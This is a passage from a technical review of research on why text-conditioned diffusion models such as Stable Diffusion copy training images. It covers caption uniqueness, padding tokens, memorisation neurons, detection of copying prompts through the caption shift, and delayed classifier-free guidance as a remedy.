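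Random labels may even encourage memorisation more directly than true labels do. Some of what the network learns from a true label is general and helps it denoise images it has never seen. Because a random label has no connection with unseen images, the network can use it to lower the training loss only by storing something about the particular training images that share it.

The weighted average suggests another difference between true and random labels. True labels keep similar pictures together, so most of a training image's nearest neighbours stay in the average. Random labels scatter them across groups, so the closest remaining image with the same label is farther away. With fewer near neighbours to blend in, the best prediction settles on a single image at a higher noise level. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) supports the idea that images with few near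 neighbours are copied more. It reports that CIFAR-10 classes with more varied pictures, such as trucks and automobiles, are copied more than airplanes and ships, which often share a plain blue background. Gu and colleagues found slightly less copying when they mixed more varied dog photographs into a training set of dogs, but they compared models trained on different sets, not classes within one model.

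### A leak that needs no copies

Copy counts register a leak only when the model reproduces a picture. In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) use a finer measure, the relative generalisation gap:

G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

L_train is the average squared error when the model reconstructs training images from noise level σ, and L_val is the same for images held out of training. If the errors are 0.010 and 0.013, the gap is 0.3, meaning the model's error is 30% higher on unseen images. A model that reconstructs both groups equally well has a gap of zero. A model can have a large gap without ever outputting a copy of a training image, and an attacker needs a large gap for membership inference.

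Kaiser and Kollmann retrained EDM on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of classes. They made the classes by running the images through DINOv2, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, and grouping similar lists with k-means clustering. The gap grew with the number of classes, mostly at higher noise levels and not at all at low ones.

The two-point example shows why. At σ = 0.2, the noisy point alone is enough to identify the image. The best prediction is already 0.9999, so a label adds almost nothing. At σ = 1, a unique label moves the best prediction from 0.20 to 1. Since sampling begins at high noise, the label has most of its influence in the early steps.

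Kaiser and Kollmann had predicted the effect from a model small enough to solve exactly. They placed training points around a circle, with held-out points between them, and imitated a network's imperfections by blurring each training point with a bell curve of width δ. The prediction becomes

D_δ(x) = (δ² · x + σ² · D*(x, σ̃)) / σ̃², where σ̃² = σ² + δ²

Here D*(x, σ̃) is the best possible prediction at the slightly higher noise level σ̃. The error pulls the prediction towards the noisy input, which favours no training image. For the earlier example with δ = 0.5, the prediction is 0.17 without a label and 0.84 with a unique one, compared with 0.20 and 1 for the perfect denoiser. When training points are dense, their blurred versions overlap and the model does nearly as well on held-out points as on the training points, but when they are sparse, it does much better on the training points.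 Adding labels makes the points sparser, because only those with the matching label affect the prediction.

The effect was weaker in the real network than on the circle. Kaiser and Kollmann suggest this is because a network's predictions for different classes depend on one another, whereas on the circle they are independent. The modest effect of ten labels in Gu and colleagues' table is consistent with this.

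This experiment cannot separate the effect of the labels' meaning from the effect of their number, because using more clusters makes each one both smaller and more specific. Labels still widened the gap even though each model made only about 2,000 passes over the data, a sixth as many as in Gu and colleagues' 50,000-image run.

### Finer labels and longer captions for 3D objects

Pu and colleagues trained models on the same 50,000 objects from a public collection and varied how detailed the condition was. Two models received class labels, one with six broad categories such as "furniture" and the other with 16 specific ones. Three others received captions that a vision-language model had written: a phrase of three to ten words, one or two sentences, or a paragraph of three to six sentences.

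Their memorisation score compares generated objects with real objects held out of training. For each one they find the distance to the nearest training object, then count the pairs in which the generated object is farther away than the held-out one. A model that generalises should win about half of these comparisons. With m generated and n held-out objects and U such pairs, the score is

Z_U = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1) / 12)

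and a negative value means that the generated objects are closer to the training set than they should be.

Memorisation rose as classes became more specific, and as captions went from phrases to sentences to paragraphs. This experiment is the closest of these to ordinary text-to-image training, because the model learned from real captions from the start. Pu and colleagues offer the same explanation as for labels, that fewer training objects fit a more detailed condition.

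The scores measure a tendency, not the number of copies. The baseline text model of Pu and colleagues scored −3.12 with 2,500 objects on each side, which works out to generated objects being farther from the training set in 47.5% of pairs instead of 50%. With so many pairs, even a small shift can give a clearly significant score. All the generated objects came from training captions, which Pu and colleagues note may lower the score even for a model that generalises.

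### How much of this applies to real captions

Many web captions, like unique labels, belong to a single image. But each of Gu and colleagues' labels had its own learned vector, unrelated to any other, whereas a text encoder gives similar vectors to captions such as "a red car on a beach" and "red car by the sea". Whatever the network learns about one of these captions will therefore affect its output for the other.

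In *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, Kim and Lee (2026) tested conditions that are unique but may resemble one another. They trained U-Nets on 32,768 grey portraits, each 32×32 pixels, and used a thumbnail of each portrait as its condition. At one network size, models given 8×8 thumbnails copied the matching training image in 91% of samples, compared with 19% for 4×4 thumbnails and 0% for 2×2. Practically every thumbnail matched only one portrait, so uniqueness alone doesn't produce copying.

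Here the more informative condition led to more copying, which seems to contradict the result with random labels. Both results probably depend on how well the network can tell one training condition from another, which is easier when conditions are detailed or when each has its own vector. A 2×2 thumbnail has only four numbers, and thousands of faces have nearly the same four, so a network that responds smoothly to its input will likely treat them alike. The same network can learn to treat labels 31,000 and 31,001 as completely different.

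Unlike a label, an 8×8 thumbnail already determines much of a 32×32 portrait, so a good model would come fairly close to the original without having memorised it. This can't fully explain the copying, since a smaller network given the same thumbnails copied only 12% of the time. With a quarter as many portraits and the widest network, even 2×2 thumbnails led to 100% copying, so a vague condition does not prevent copying when the training set is small.

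Real captions should fall somewhere between ten class labels and 50,000 unique ones. Longer and more specific captions are closer to unique labels, as the 3D experiment suggests, while stock phrases shared by many images are closer to classes. Other differences make it hard to say where a given model falls. Kim and Lee feed the condition in as an extra image channel, while text-to-image models use cross-attention, and the paper leaves open how the method of conditioning affects memorisation. Their analysis also assumes one image per condition, which fails for web data because pictures are duplicated and captions are templated. Gu and colleagues also tested text prompts, but by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from captions.

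Kim and Lee also gave their models thumbnails of portraits that were not in the training set. Fewer than 0.2% of the resulting images were copies of a training portrait, except when the widest network was given 2×2 thumbnails, where 1.9% were. If captions behave similarly, a user who writes a new prompt will rarely trigger a copy, but an attacker who has the training captions will do so much more often.

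## Changing the captions used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion

Training a text-to-image model from scratch for every kind of caption would cost too much, so studies of real captions usually fine-tune a pretrained Stable Diffusion model on a few hundred to ten thousand images and vary only the captions. Because the pretrained model has already learned from millions of captioned images, none of these experiments includes a truly unconditional model.

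### Four kinds of caption

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned the U-Net of Stable Diffusion v2.1 and left its text encoder and autoencoder unchanged. Each run took 100,000 steps of 16 images, which is 160 passes over a set of 10,000. For the main caption experiment they used Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten classes such as churches, parachutes and golf balls. It has no captions, so they supplied four kinds:

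- "An image" for every picture
- "An image of" followed by the class name
- a description of each picture written by BLIP, a captioning model
- six random tokens (words or pieces of words), different for each picture

Somepalli and colleagues generated 4,000 images from each model, using its training captions as prompts, and scored them with SSCD, a network that recognises copied images. SSCD turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists, which is 1 for identical images. A score above 0.5 usually means the generated image copies at least an object from a training image. Most generated images copy nothing, so an average would hide the few that do. They therefore report the 95th percentile, the score that only the 200 closest matches exceed.

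Of the four fine-tuned models, the one trained with the same caption for every picture copied least, and the one trained with BLIP's descriptions copied most. All four copied more than Stable Diffusion did before fine-tuning. Random captions led to less copying than BLIP's descriptions, although each random caption was used for only one picture.

This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, where a unique label for each image gave the most copying. One likely reason is that the text encoder was frozen. An encoder trained on real sentences may give random strings vectors that the U-Net can't easily tell apart. When Somepalli and colleagues trained the text encoder as well, copying rose for all four kinds of caption, and most for the descriptions and the random tokens. They also made far fewer passes over the data than Gu and colleagues did, so their models had less time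 to learn arbitrary pairings.

Making captions vaguer reduces copying even when they still describe the picture. *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023) fine-tuned the same version of Stable Diffusion on 10,000 LAION images. The replication score was 0.662 with the original captions, 0.529 with more general ones and 0.449 with five-word captions.

The "An image" model differs from an unconditional model because it still has cross-attention layers, receives text vectors, and starts from weights trained on varied captions. Its results show what happens when the text no longer distinguishes one picture from another, and a network without text may behave differently. On CIFAR-10, models trained with a single shared label copied about as much as models trained without labels, but those models were trained from scratch.

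Somepalli and colleagues nevertheless state that copying is common in text-conditional models and often absent from unconditional ones. The evidence about unconditional models comes from earlier ones that stopped copying once the training set reached around 30,000 images. Stable Diffusion copies despite a far larger training set, but, as with the extraction attacks, text is not the only difference between the models.

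### Duplicated pictures with the same caption or a new one

Somepalli and colleagues also varied how often a picture appeared in training and whether its caption changed. On 10,000 LAION images without added duplicates, the 95th-percentile similarity was 0.638. When they made some pictures five times as likely to appear, similarity rose to 0.663 if each duplicated picture kept its caption, and fell to 0.576 if its caption varied among 20 written by BLIP.

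Varying the captions of every picture had a larger effect. With no duplicates, giving each picture 20 new captions in addition to the original reduced similarity from 0.638 to 0.420. The model trained on each picture about 160 times either way, but with 21 captions it trained on each picture-caption pair only about eight times. The number of passes and the size of the dataset can't explain the drop. Part of it may come from BLIP's captions being less specific than the originals, but that is also an effect of the captions.

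The same pattern appears in Stable Diffusion's original training data. The researchers found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical pictures in a sample of eight million LAION images. When they prompted Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 40 captions from each group, it reproduced pictures only from groups whose captions were also similar. This is a correlation across a small number of groups, but it doesn't depend on fine-tuning. The result also suggests that the heavily duplicated pictures in Carlini and colleagues' extraction attack on Stable Diffusion may have been easy to recover partly because their captions repeated too.

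A prompt doesn't have to match a training caption to produce an image that closely resembles a training image. Somepalli and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts from real users through Stable Diffusion v2.1 and compared the results with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the total. About 1,200 results, or 1.2%, had a similarity score above 0.5. Some of these were false matches between images with simple textures, and the search would have missed copies of images in the other 60%.

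### "A picture" against "a picture of a church"

Gu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on Imagenette, but counted copies with the one-third rule. They captioned every image "a picture" for one model, and "a picture of" followed by the class name for the other. They generated 10,000 images from each model.

They trained in two ways. Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the U-Net. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original weight matrix W alone and trains a correction to it:

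W' = W + B · A

B has r columns and A has r rows, so a small rank r means few trainable weights. The table gives memorisation ratios for full fine-tuning and for the largest adapter.

| Training images | 400 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 400 | 200 |
| Full, "a picture" | 21.95% | 20.63% | 7.30% | 2.85% | 0.06% |
| Full, with class name | 46.89% | 38.79% | 20.46% | 10.67% | 0.21% |
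| LoRA (r = 1,024), "a picture" | 0.76% | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| LoRA (r = 1,024), with class name | 8.77% | 2.07% | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Adding the class name to the captions roughly doubled copying with 400 training images and nearly quadrupled it with 1,000. Small adapters of rank 16 produced almost no copies with either caption. Each pair of models was trained on the same images for the same number of passes, so the captions account for the difference.

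The fall in copying from left to right is harder to interpret because every run stopped after 400,000 image presentations, so models trained on larger sets also made fewer passes through their data.

Gu and colleagues compare the two captions to one label and ten labels on CIFAR-10. The parallel is reasonable, but Stable Diffusion had already learned what "church" means before fine-tuning, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the number of different captions from the effect of what they say. The experiment with random labels on CIFAR-10 could separate the two, and there the meaning of the labels made little difference.

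### Training on noisy copies of the pictures

If copying came mainly from the images, hiding them from the network should reduce it. In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) make one noisy copy of each training picture at a chosen noise level. Above that level, the network trains only on these copies, with a loss that corrects for the noise already in them. Below the chosen level, it trains on the clean pictures as usual. The high-noise steps settle an image's layout, so the network should be less able to reproduce a whole picture but still able to learn fine detail.

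Shah and colleagues first tested this method on unconditional models trained on very small datasets. With 300 CIFAR-10 images, it cut the share of near-exact copies from 56.6% to 9.6% and slightly improved image quality. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 10,000 captioned LAION images, with and without remedies aimed at the text. One remedy, from Somepalli and colleagues, adds noise to the encoded caption, and the other, from Wen, Liu, Chen and Lyu, skips training examples whose caption changes the prediction unusually strongly.

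| Training method | Mean similarity | 95th percentile | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.378 | 0.649 | 0.306 | 18.18 |
| Noisy pictures | 0.373 | 0.636 | 0.305 | 18.34 |
| Noisy captions | 0.319 | 0.573 | 0.302 | 20.55 |
| Noisy captions and pictures | 0.308 | 0.547 | 0.306 | 21.30 |
| Skipping examples | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.293 | 21.44 |
| Skipping examples, noisy pictures | 0.192 | 0.267 | 0.293 | 20.74 |

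The CLIP score measures how well images match their prompts, and a lower FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) means better images. Training on noisy pictures alone lowered the 95th percentile by only 0.013, while noisy captions lowered it by 0.076. Shah and colleagues conclude that text conditioning is the main source of memorisation in these models.

The weak result for noisy pictures is poor evidence for this conclusion, because the method's benefit also shrank as the unconditional training sets grew. With 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the share of near-exact copies only from 0.08% to 0.06%, so it might have done little at 10,000 images even without text. The success of the text remedies is better evidence, though skipping an example also means training on that picture less often. Noisy captions avoid this problem and still reduced copying.

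### Which parts of the prompt matter

Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, turns every prompt into 77 vectors. The first belongs to a start token, the next ones to the prompt's words, and the rest to an end token and padding. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to and including its own, so the start vector is the same for every prompt, while the end and padding vectors reflect the whole prompt.

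Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, measured how Stable Diffusion v1.4 divides its attention among these vectors. With ordinary prompts, more than 80% went to the start token, which carries no information about the picture. With prompts known to trigger copies, much more went to a few of the other tokens, and it stayed there throughout sampling. Entropy measures how widely attention spreads:

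E = −Σ_i a_i log a_i

where a_i is the average share of attention on token i. Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, while shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.09. Late in sampling, entropy was higher for the copying prompts, because their attention had moved away from the start token.

The entropy of one layer at the first sampling step separated copying prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.993. This may overstate the method's performance, because the copying prompts were web captions and ChatGPT wrote the ordinary ones, so the two sets could also differ in style.

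Interventions give firmer evidence that these tokens cause copying. Ren and colleagues blocked tokens one at a time, starting with those that received the least attention. Blocking 60% of the tokens barely changed copied images, but ordinary images changed quickly. They then blocked the end and padding tokens and increased the attention on the start token, and average similarity to the training pictures fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3.

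Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, trace much of the memorisation to padding. CLIP's training directly optimises only the end token's vector, which summarises the whole caption. Stable Diffusion v1.4 pads short prompts by repeating the end token, so the U-Net receives near-copies of that summary. All previously reported prompts that trigger copying have fewer than 40 tokens, which leaves more than 30 near-copies.

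Kim and No tested 458 prompts that reliably reproduce a training image. When they set the vectors for the prompt's words to zero, the output's similarity to the original output still averaged 0.42. When they instead set the end and padding vectors to zero, which summarise the prompt, similarity fell to 0.04 and the images were badly degraded. The wording therefore matters because it determines this summary, while the individual word vectors contribute little to the copy. A summary specific to one caption can identify an image much as a unique label does.

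Copying largely disappears in Stable Diffusion v2.1, which doesn't pad with the end token. Kim and No count this as support for their explanation, but v2.1's developers also removed duplicates from its training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the padding.

### A few neurons or the whole network

Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons responsible for copying in the cross-attention layers. They searched the layers that compute the values V, using 500 prompts that trigger copies. For each neuron they compared its activation a on a copying prompt with its mean μ and standard deviation σ on ordinary prompts:

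z = (a − μ) / σ

They switched off the neurons with the most unusual activations, lowering the threshold for what counted as unusual until the first denoising steps from different starting noises no longer looked alike. They then switched these neurons back on in turn and kept off only those the model needed for copying.

For prompts that produce exact copies, the median number of neurons linked to memorisation was four, and 28 prompts had only one. Switching these neurons off lowered the median similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left it at 0.80. Prompts that reproduce only a template, such as a phone case with varying designs, had a median of 21 neurons linked to memorisation.

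Hintersdorf and colleagues caution that these neurons trigger the copying while other parts of the network carry it out. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, tested whether the pictures survive without the neurons. They started from the encoded caption y of a memorised picture and adjusted it to lower the denoising loss on that picture, while keeping the pruned network's weights fixed:

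y ← y − η · ∇_y L

where η is the step size. They repeated this 50 times with fresh noise and timesteps, then generated images from the adjusted vectors.

With the neurons removed, the original captions still reproduced 20% of the pictures, and the adjusted vectors reproduced 99%. After pruning with Wanda, which removes individual weights elsewhere in the U-Net, the figures were 0% and 72%. A long enough search can make a model produce almost any picture, so the researchers also ran the same 50-step search on pictures that the model had not memorised. It reproduced almost none of them, and reproducing them reliably took more than 500 steps.

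The attack needs the picture itself, so an outsider can't use it to discover unknown training images, but it does show that pruning left the pictures in the weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues also found that vectors scattered across the text space could trigger the same picture, that these vectors produced different activations inside the network, and that different pruning methods selected different weights for the same picture. They removed pictures more reliably by fine-tuning the whole U-Net against newly adjusted vectors.

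Both sets of results make sense if a few neurons connect a caption to a picture that the network stores more widely. Sharma and Martiniani's experiments also suggest this, since Stable Diffusion often kept reproducing the Ann Graham Lotz portrait after they removed the caption. It is therefore easier to stop a caption from triggering a picture than to remove the picture from the network.

### Copying less while strengthening the words

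Many remedies weaken the influence of the text. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), for example, reduces cross-attention at the positions in a prompt that matter most for copying. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, instead strengthen the words of the prompt. They leave the weights unchanged and alter cross-attention during sampling in three ways:

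1. For the first 5 of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion v1.4, spread each token's attention over its neighbours with a bell curve.
2. Multiply the attention on the prompt's words by 2.
3. Multiply the attention on the padding after the first end token by 0.1.

Suppose one word in the middle of a long prompt holds all the attention, a weight of 1. Spreading that attention with a Gaussian of standard deviation 1 leaves the word with 0.399, and doubling raises this to 0.798. The total attention on the prompt's words has doubled, so the model receives more text information overall, but with less emphasis on any single word.

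On prompts known to trigger copies, the full method lowered average similarity to the training pictures from 0.547 to 0.209, but the images followed their prompts less closely, with the CLIP score falling from 0.303 to 0.269. Without the spreading, similarity was 0.205 and the CLIP score 0.260, so the reduction in copying comes from the changed weights, and the spreading restores some of the match to the prompt.

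The reduction in similarity probably comes mostly from the lower multiplier on the padding. Raising the multiplier on the words from 1 to 2, with everything else fixed, improved the CLIP score and left similarity about the same. Lowering the multiplier on the padding reduced similarity. This fits Kim and No's finding that the padding vectors drive copying.

Joo and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with the view that text causes copying, because their method strengthens the part of the text that contributes little to copying and weakens the part that contributes most. The result does contradict the simpler idea that increasing the influence of text always produces more copies.

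Another of their experiments separates the direction in which the caption shifts the prediction from the size of that shift. When they kept the original direction but used the size their method produces, similarity fell only from 0.547 to 0.499. When they used their method's direction with the original size, it fell to 0.343. Copying in these prompts thus depends more on the direction of the shift than on its size.

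## Turning classifier-free guidance up and down

Joo and colleagues changed the size of the caption shift partway through sampling to see whether this would affect copying. Classifier-free guidance changes the size at every step by multiplying the shift by the guidance scale s.

The guidance scale changes how images are sampled, not what the network has stored. It therefore matters to an attacker who sees finished images, but not to one who reads individual noise predictions. A picture that dominates the output at one scale might never appear at another, although the network has memorised it to the same degree.

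### Spotting a copying prompt from its caption shift

With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise decides much of the picture. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, noticed that different prompts often produce similar layouts and colours when they share the same starting noise. A prompt that triggers copying produces the same picture from any starting noise, so the caption must be overriding the noise. They therefore measured how far the caption moves the noise prediction, averaged over the T sampling steps:

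d = (1/T) Σ_t ‖ε(x_t, caption) − ε(x_t, empty)‖

A prompt counts as memorised if d is above a threshold, which the model's owner sets by measuring d on ordinary prompts.

The test used 500 prompts that make Stable Diffusion v1 reproduce a training image. The researchers added 2,000 prompts that they assumed to be harmless, 500 each from LAION captions, COCO captions, a website for image-generator users, and random strings. For comparison, they also ran the test from Carlini and colleagues' extraction attack, which generates several images from a prompt and checks whether they agree. They measured agreement with the original pixel distance and with the copy-detection network SSCD.

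| Test | Images per prompt | Sampling steps | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption shift | 1 | 1 | 0.960 | 76.0% | 0.2 |
| Caption shift | 1 | 10 | 0.989 | 94.4% | 1.9 |
| Caption shift | 4 | 1 | 0.990 | 91.2% | 0.8 |
| Caption shift | 32 | 10 | 0.999 | 98.8% | 15.0 |
| Agreement, pixel distance | 16 | 50 | 0.676 | 27.1% | 40.7 |
| Agreement, SSCD | 16 | 50 | 0.934 | 52.3% | 39.6 |

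A sampler that uses guidance already computes predictions with and without the caption at every step, so the caption-shift test adds no calls to the network. Scoring one image at the first step takes two calls, while generating 16 finished images takes 1,600. The first-step score also doesn't depend on the guidance scale, because the input is pure noise that guidance has not yet changed.

Prompts that reproduce only a template, such as a layout with changing colours, usually have a smaller shift than prompts that reproduce a whole picture, so they are harder to detect.

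A false-positive rate of 1% is high for a service where copying is rare. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers a copy, then among 100,000 prompts the one-step test with a single image would find 76 of the 100 that trigger copies and wrongly flag 999 others. The test also applies only to prompts that trigger copies, because the size of the shift does not identify ordinary members of the training set.

### Shrinking the shift

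The shift also helps find the words responsible for the copying. Wen and colleagues calculated how much a small change in each token's vector affects the shift's size. In their examples, replacing the two tokens with the largest effect stopped the copying, while extensive changes to the tokens with the smallest effect did not. Some of the tokens with the largest effect were symbols or trivial words that a person would be unlikely to suspect.

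Their remedy for a trained model adjusts the encoded caption before sampling. It uses gradient descent to shrink the shift at the first step, and stops after ten rounds or at a chosen target size so that the caption keeps most of its meaning. A shift that starts smaller also stays smaller at later steps. The adjustment takes up to six seconds per prompt.

Their remedy during training is to skip examples, a method that Shah and colleagues later tested. Measuring each example's shift requires an extra prediction with the empty prompt, which made training take about 10% longer.

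To test both remedies, the researchers fine-tuned five Stable Diffusion models. Each model's training data mixed 120,000 pictures that appeared once with a different set of 200 pictures that each appeared 200 times. Both remedies gave a better trade-off between reducing copies and following the prompt than inserting random tokens did.

The effect of prompt adjustment depends heavily on the target. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization*, repeated the adjustment on a model fine-tuned in the same way. Average similarity to the training images was 0.551 without the adjustment, 0.515 with a target of 3, and 0.281 with a target of 1.

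### How one guided step affects the next

A large shift at the first step is a reliable sign of copying, but it isn't obvious why the first step should decide the finished picture. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* derives the connection from clean-image predictions. Write D_cap for the clean image predicted with the caption and D_empty for the one predicted with the empty prompt. The guidance formula has the same form as for noise:

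D_guided = D_empty + s · (D_cap − D_empty)

For a memorised picture, D_cap starts close to the picture and D_empty starts close to the average of the training images. The first guided prediction therefore lands near a point s times as far from the average as the picture is. The paper proves that this happens with high probability when the network's loss on the picture and its caption is low enough, but the bound on the probability of failure grows with s².

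The earlier two-point example, with training images at −1 and +1, shows the size of the effect. For x = 0.2 at σ = 1, D_empty is 0.20, and D_cap is 1 if +1 has a unique label. With s = 7.5,

D_guided = 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.80 = 6.2

which is far past the training image. The sampler does not output this value. It moves only part of the way towards it, to a noisy image x' at a slightly lower noise level σ':

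x' = r · x + (1 − r) · D_guided, where r = σ'/σ

If σ' is 0.8, then x' = 0.16 + 1.24 = 1.4. A step using only the empty-prompt prediction would have stayed at 0.2. In general, the two steps differ by

x' − x'_empty = s · (1 − r) · (D_cap − D_empty)

which is 7.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.2 here.

The network makes both of its next predictions from x'. The caption therefore influences the next empty-prompt prediction too, even though that prediction receives no text. The paper gives an exact identity for this influence:

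D'_empty(x') − D'_empty(x'_empty) = s · (1 − r) · ∫₀¹ J(z_u) · (D_cap − D_empty) du

D'_empty is the empty-prompt prediction at the new noise level, and J is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to its input. The point z_u moves along the straight line from x'_empty to x' as u goes from 0 to 1.

In the example, the empty-prompt prediction at σ' = 0.8 is 0.30 for an input of 0.2, but 0.975 for an input of 1.4. One guided step has therefore brought the prediction almost to the training image. The next guided prediction is 0.975 + 7.5 × 0.025, or about 1.16. The overshoot has shrunk from 5.2 to 0.16, and sampling then settles at 1. With s = 1, the first step reaches only 0.36 and the next empty-prompt prediction is 0.51, so the two predictions take longer to agree.

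The researchers looked for these effects in Stable Diffusion v1.4 at s = 7.5, with 20 images for each of 446 prompts. They classed a prompt as memorised if at least one of its 20 images had an SSCD similarity above 0.7 to the training picture, and 135 prompts met this criterion. Compared with the other prompts, these had a first captioned prediction closer to the training picture and a first guided prediction closer to the overshot point in the theory.

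The measured change in the next empty-prompt prediction matched the integral, which is expected for any prompt if the calculation is accurate, because the identity is exact. More informatively, the change tended to be larger in runs that ended closer to the training picture. Two other models gave similar results. Every run used the same scale, so these experiments don't test the effect of changing s.

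### The attraction basin

Jain and colleagues describe how the early steps can trap sampling in a memorised picture's attraction basin, the set of noisy images and timesteps from which guided sampling ends at or very near that picture with high probability. They imagine the basin as a funnel, wide at pure noise and narrower as the noise falls. If guidance starts inside the funnel, different starting noises all lead to the same picture.

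To find the edge of the basin, they began sampling at s = 0, which follows only the empty prompt, and switched to normal guidance at different timesteps. One prompt was a headline about the musician St. Vincent's radio show. Switching at t = 779 or earlier gave the memorised picture, but switching one sampling step later, at t = 759, gave a different one.

The caption shift fell steeply at about the same point. When guidance was on from the start, the shift stayed high until the end. This seems to conflict with *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, where the difference between the two predictions peaks early and then declines under guidance. The results probably differ because Jain and colleagues compare noise predictions, while the other paper compares predicted clean images. Converting a difference in noise to a difference in clean images multiplies it by σ, which falls towards zero during sampling.

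The edge of the basin differs between models. In a Stable Diffusion v2.1 model fine-tuned on 10,000 LAION images, Jain and colleagues found it at t = 500 across samples. In the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, it was at about t = 800 for one example and t = 650 for another, and it also moved when they changed only the starting noise.

### What happens when guidance starts late

Both accounts imply that delaying guidance should reduce copying. According to *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, each step at s = 0 avoids a push that would otherwise be s · (1 − r) · (D_cap − D_empty), so every extra step of delay should help a little, as should a lower scale. The basin account instead implies a threshold, and a delay should prevent the copy only if it lasts long enough for the sample to leave the basin.

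The theory does not guarantee that delayed guidance is safe. Given a unique caption, a perfect denoiser predicts the training image at every noise level, even when a different picture is forming, so late guidance in the two-point example would still pull towards +1. Delay can therefore produce a good new picture only if a real network's captioned prediction stops pointing at the training image once a different picture starts to form. The steep fall in the caption shift suggests that it does. The network was never trained on that caption with any other picture, so it probably relies then on what it learned from similar captions.

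Jain and colleagues tested two ways to choose when to turn guidance on. For models whose basin ends at a fixed timestep, they turned it on at that timestep. For the others, they tracked the caption shift during sampling and turned guidance on after its first dip. They also tried opposite guidance, which uses a negative guidance scale before the switch to push the image out of the basin sooner. They tried this because turning guidance on very late leaves few steps for the prompt to shape the image, so the result resembles what the model generates without a prompt.

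The table compares these methods with prompt adjustment on two fine-tuned models, one trained on 10,000 pictures and one on a set that included 200 heavily repeated pictures. Similarity is again measured by the SSCD score.

| | 10,000 pictures: similarity, 95th percentile | CLIP | FID | Repeated pictures: mean similarity | 95th percentile | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.650 | 0.303 | 16.8 | 0.551 | 0.798 | 0.311 |
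| Prompt adjustment | 0.385 | 0.290 | 16.7 | 0.281 | 0.604 | 0.305 |
| Delayed guidance | 0.286 | 0.298 | 19.8 | 0.287 | 0.589 | 0.302 |
| Opposite, then normal guidance | 0.381 | 0.302 | 15.7 | 0.284 | 0.692 | 0.291 |

Delayed guidance clearly reduced copying in both models. It did better than prompt adjustment on the 10,000 pictures and about as well on the repeated ones, where prompt adjustment had a target of 1. Opposite guidance improved image quality in the first model, but in both models it left more high-similarity images than a simple delay.

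On 500 prompts that trigger copies in the original Stable Diffusion v1.4, opposite guidance followed by normal guidance reduced mean similarity from 0.551 to 0.261. But the 95th percentile fell only from 0.926 to 0.868, so at least one image in twenty was still very close to a training image. The first dip in the caption shift may not always mark the edge of the basin.

The evidence for a sharp threshold comes from individual prompts like the St. Vincent headline. A model fine-tuned on Imagenette, which had few exact copies to begin with, changed more gradually. Starting guidance at t = 700 reduced the 95th-percentile similarity from 0.370 to 0.302, and starting at t = 600 reduced it to 0.276. Both accounts could therefore be right, with a threshold for pictures the model reproduces exactly and a gradual effect for looser resemblance.

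Delayed guidance adds almost no computing time. Jain and colleagues measured 1.26 seconds per image, the same as ordinary sampling, compared with 2.86 seconds for prompt adjustment. But it requires first detecting the prompts that cause copying, because ordinary prompts have no steep fall in the caption shift to show when to switch. It would therefore be misapplied whenever the detector wrongly flagged an ordinary prompt.

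A later benchmark by Joo and colleagues included opposite guidance with an automatic switch, prompt adjustment, and a method that searches for starting noise with a weaker caption shift, so that sampling leaves the basin earlier. The noise search reduced similarity to 0.227 on Stable Diffusion v1.4, which shows that the starting noise still matters for prompts that trigger copying. Joo and colleagues' own attention-based method reached the same similarity with a better match to the prompt (a CLIP score of 0.273 against 0.265). None of the alternatives beat any of its four settings on both similarity and CLIP score.

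### Why more guidance can mean less copying

Delaying guidance turns it off for only part of a run. Two studies instead varied its strength, and in both, measured memorisation rose at first and then fell.

In *Beyond Sample Copying*, Kaiser and Kollmann measured the generalisation gap on guided one-step reconstructions from a model trained on ImageNet pictures with class labels. Their guidance weight w is 0 when there is no guidance, so s = 1 + w. The gap grew at small and moderate weights and shrank considerably at larger ones.

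Their simplified model of points on a circle had predicted a steady increase. Image quality was best at about w = 0.9, or s = 1.9. Autoguidance, which replaces the empty-prompt prediction with one from a weaker version of the same model, produced the same rise and fall, so the fall is not specific to guidance by labels.

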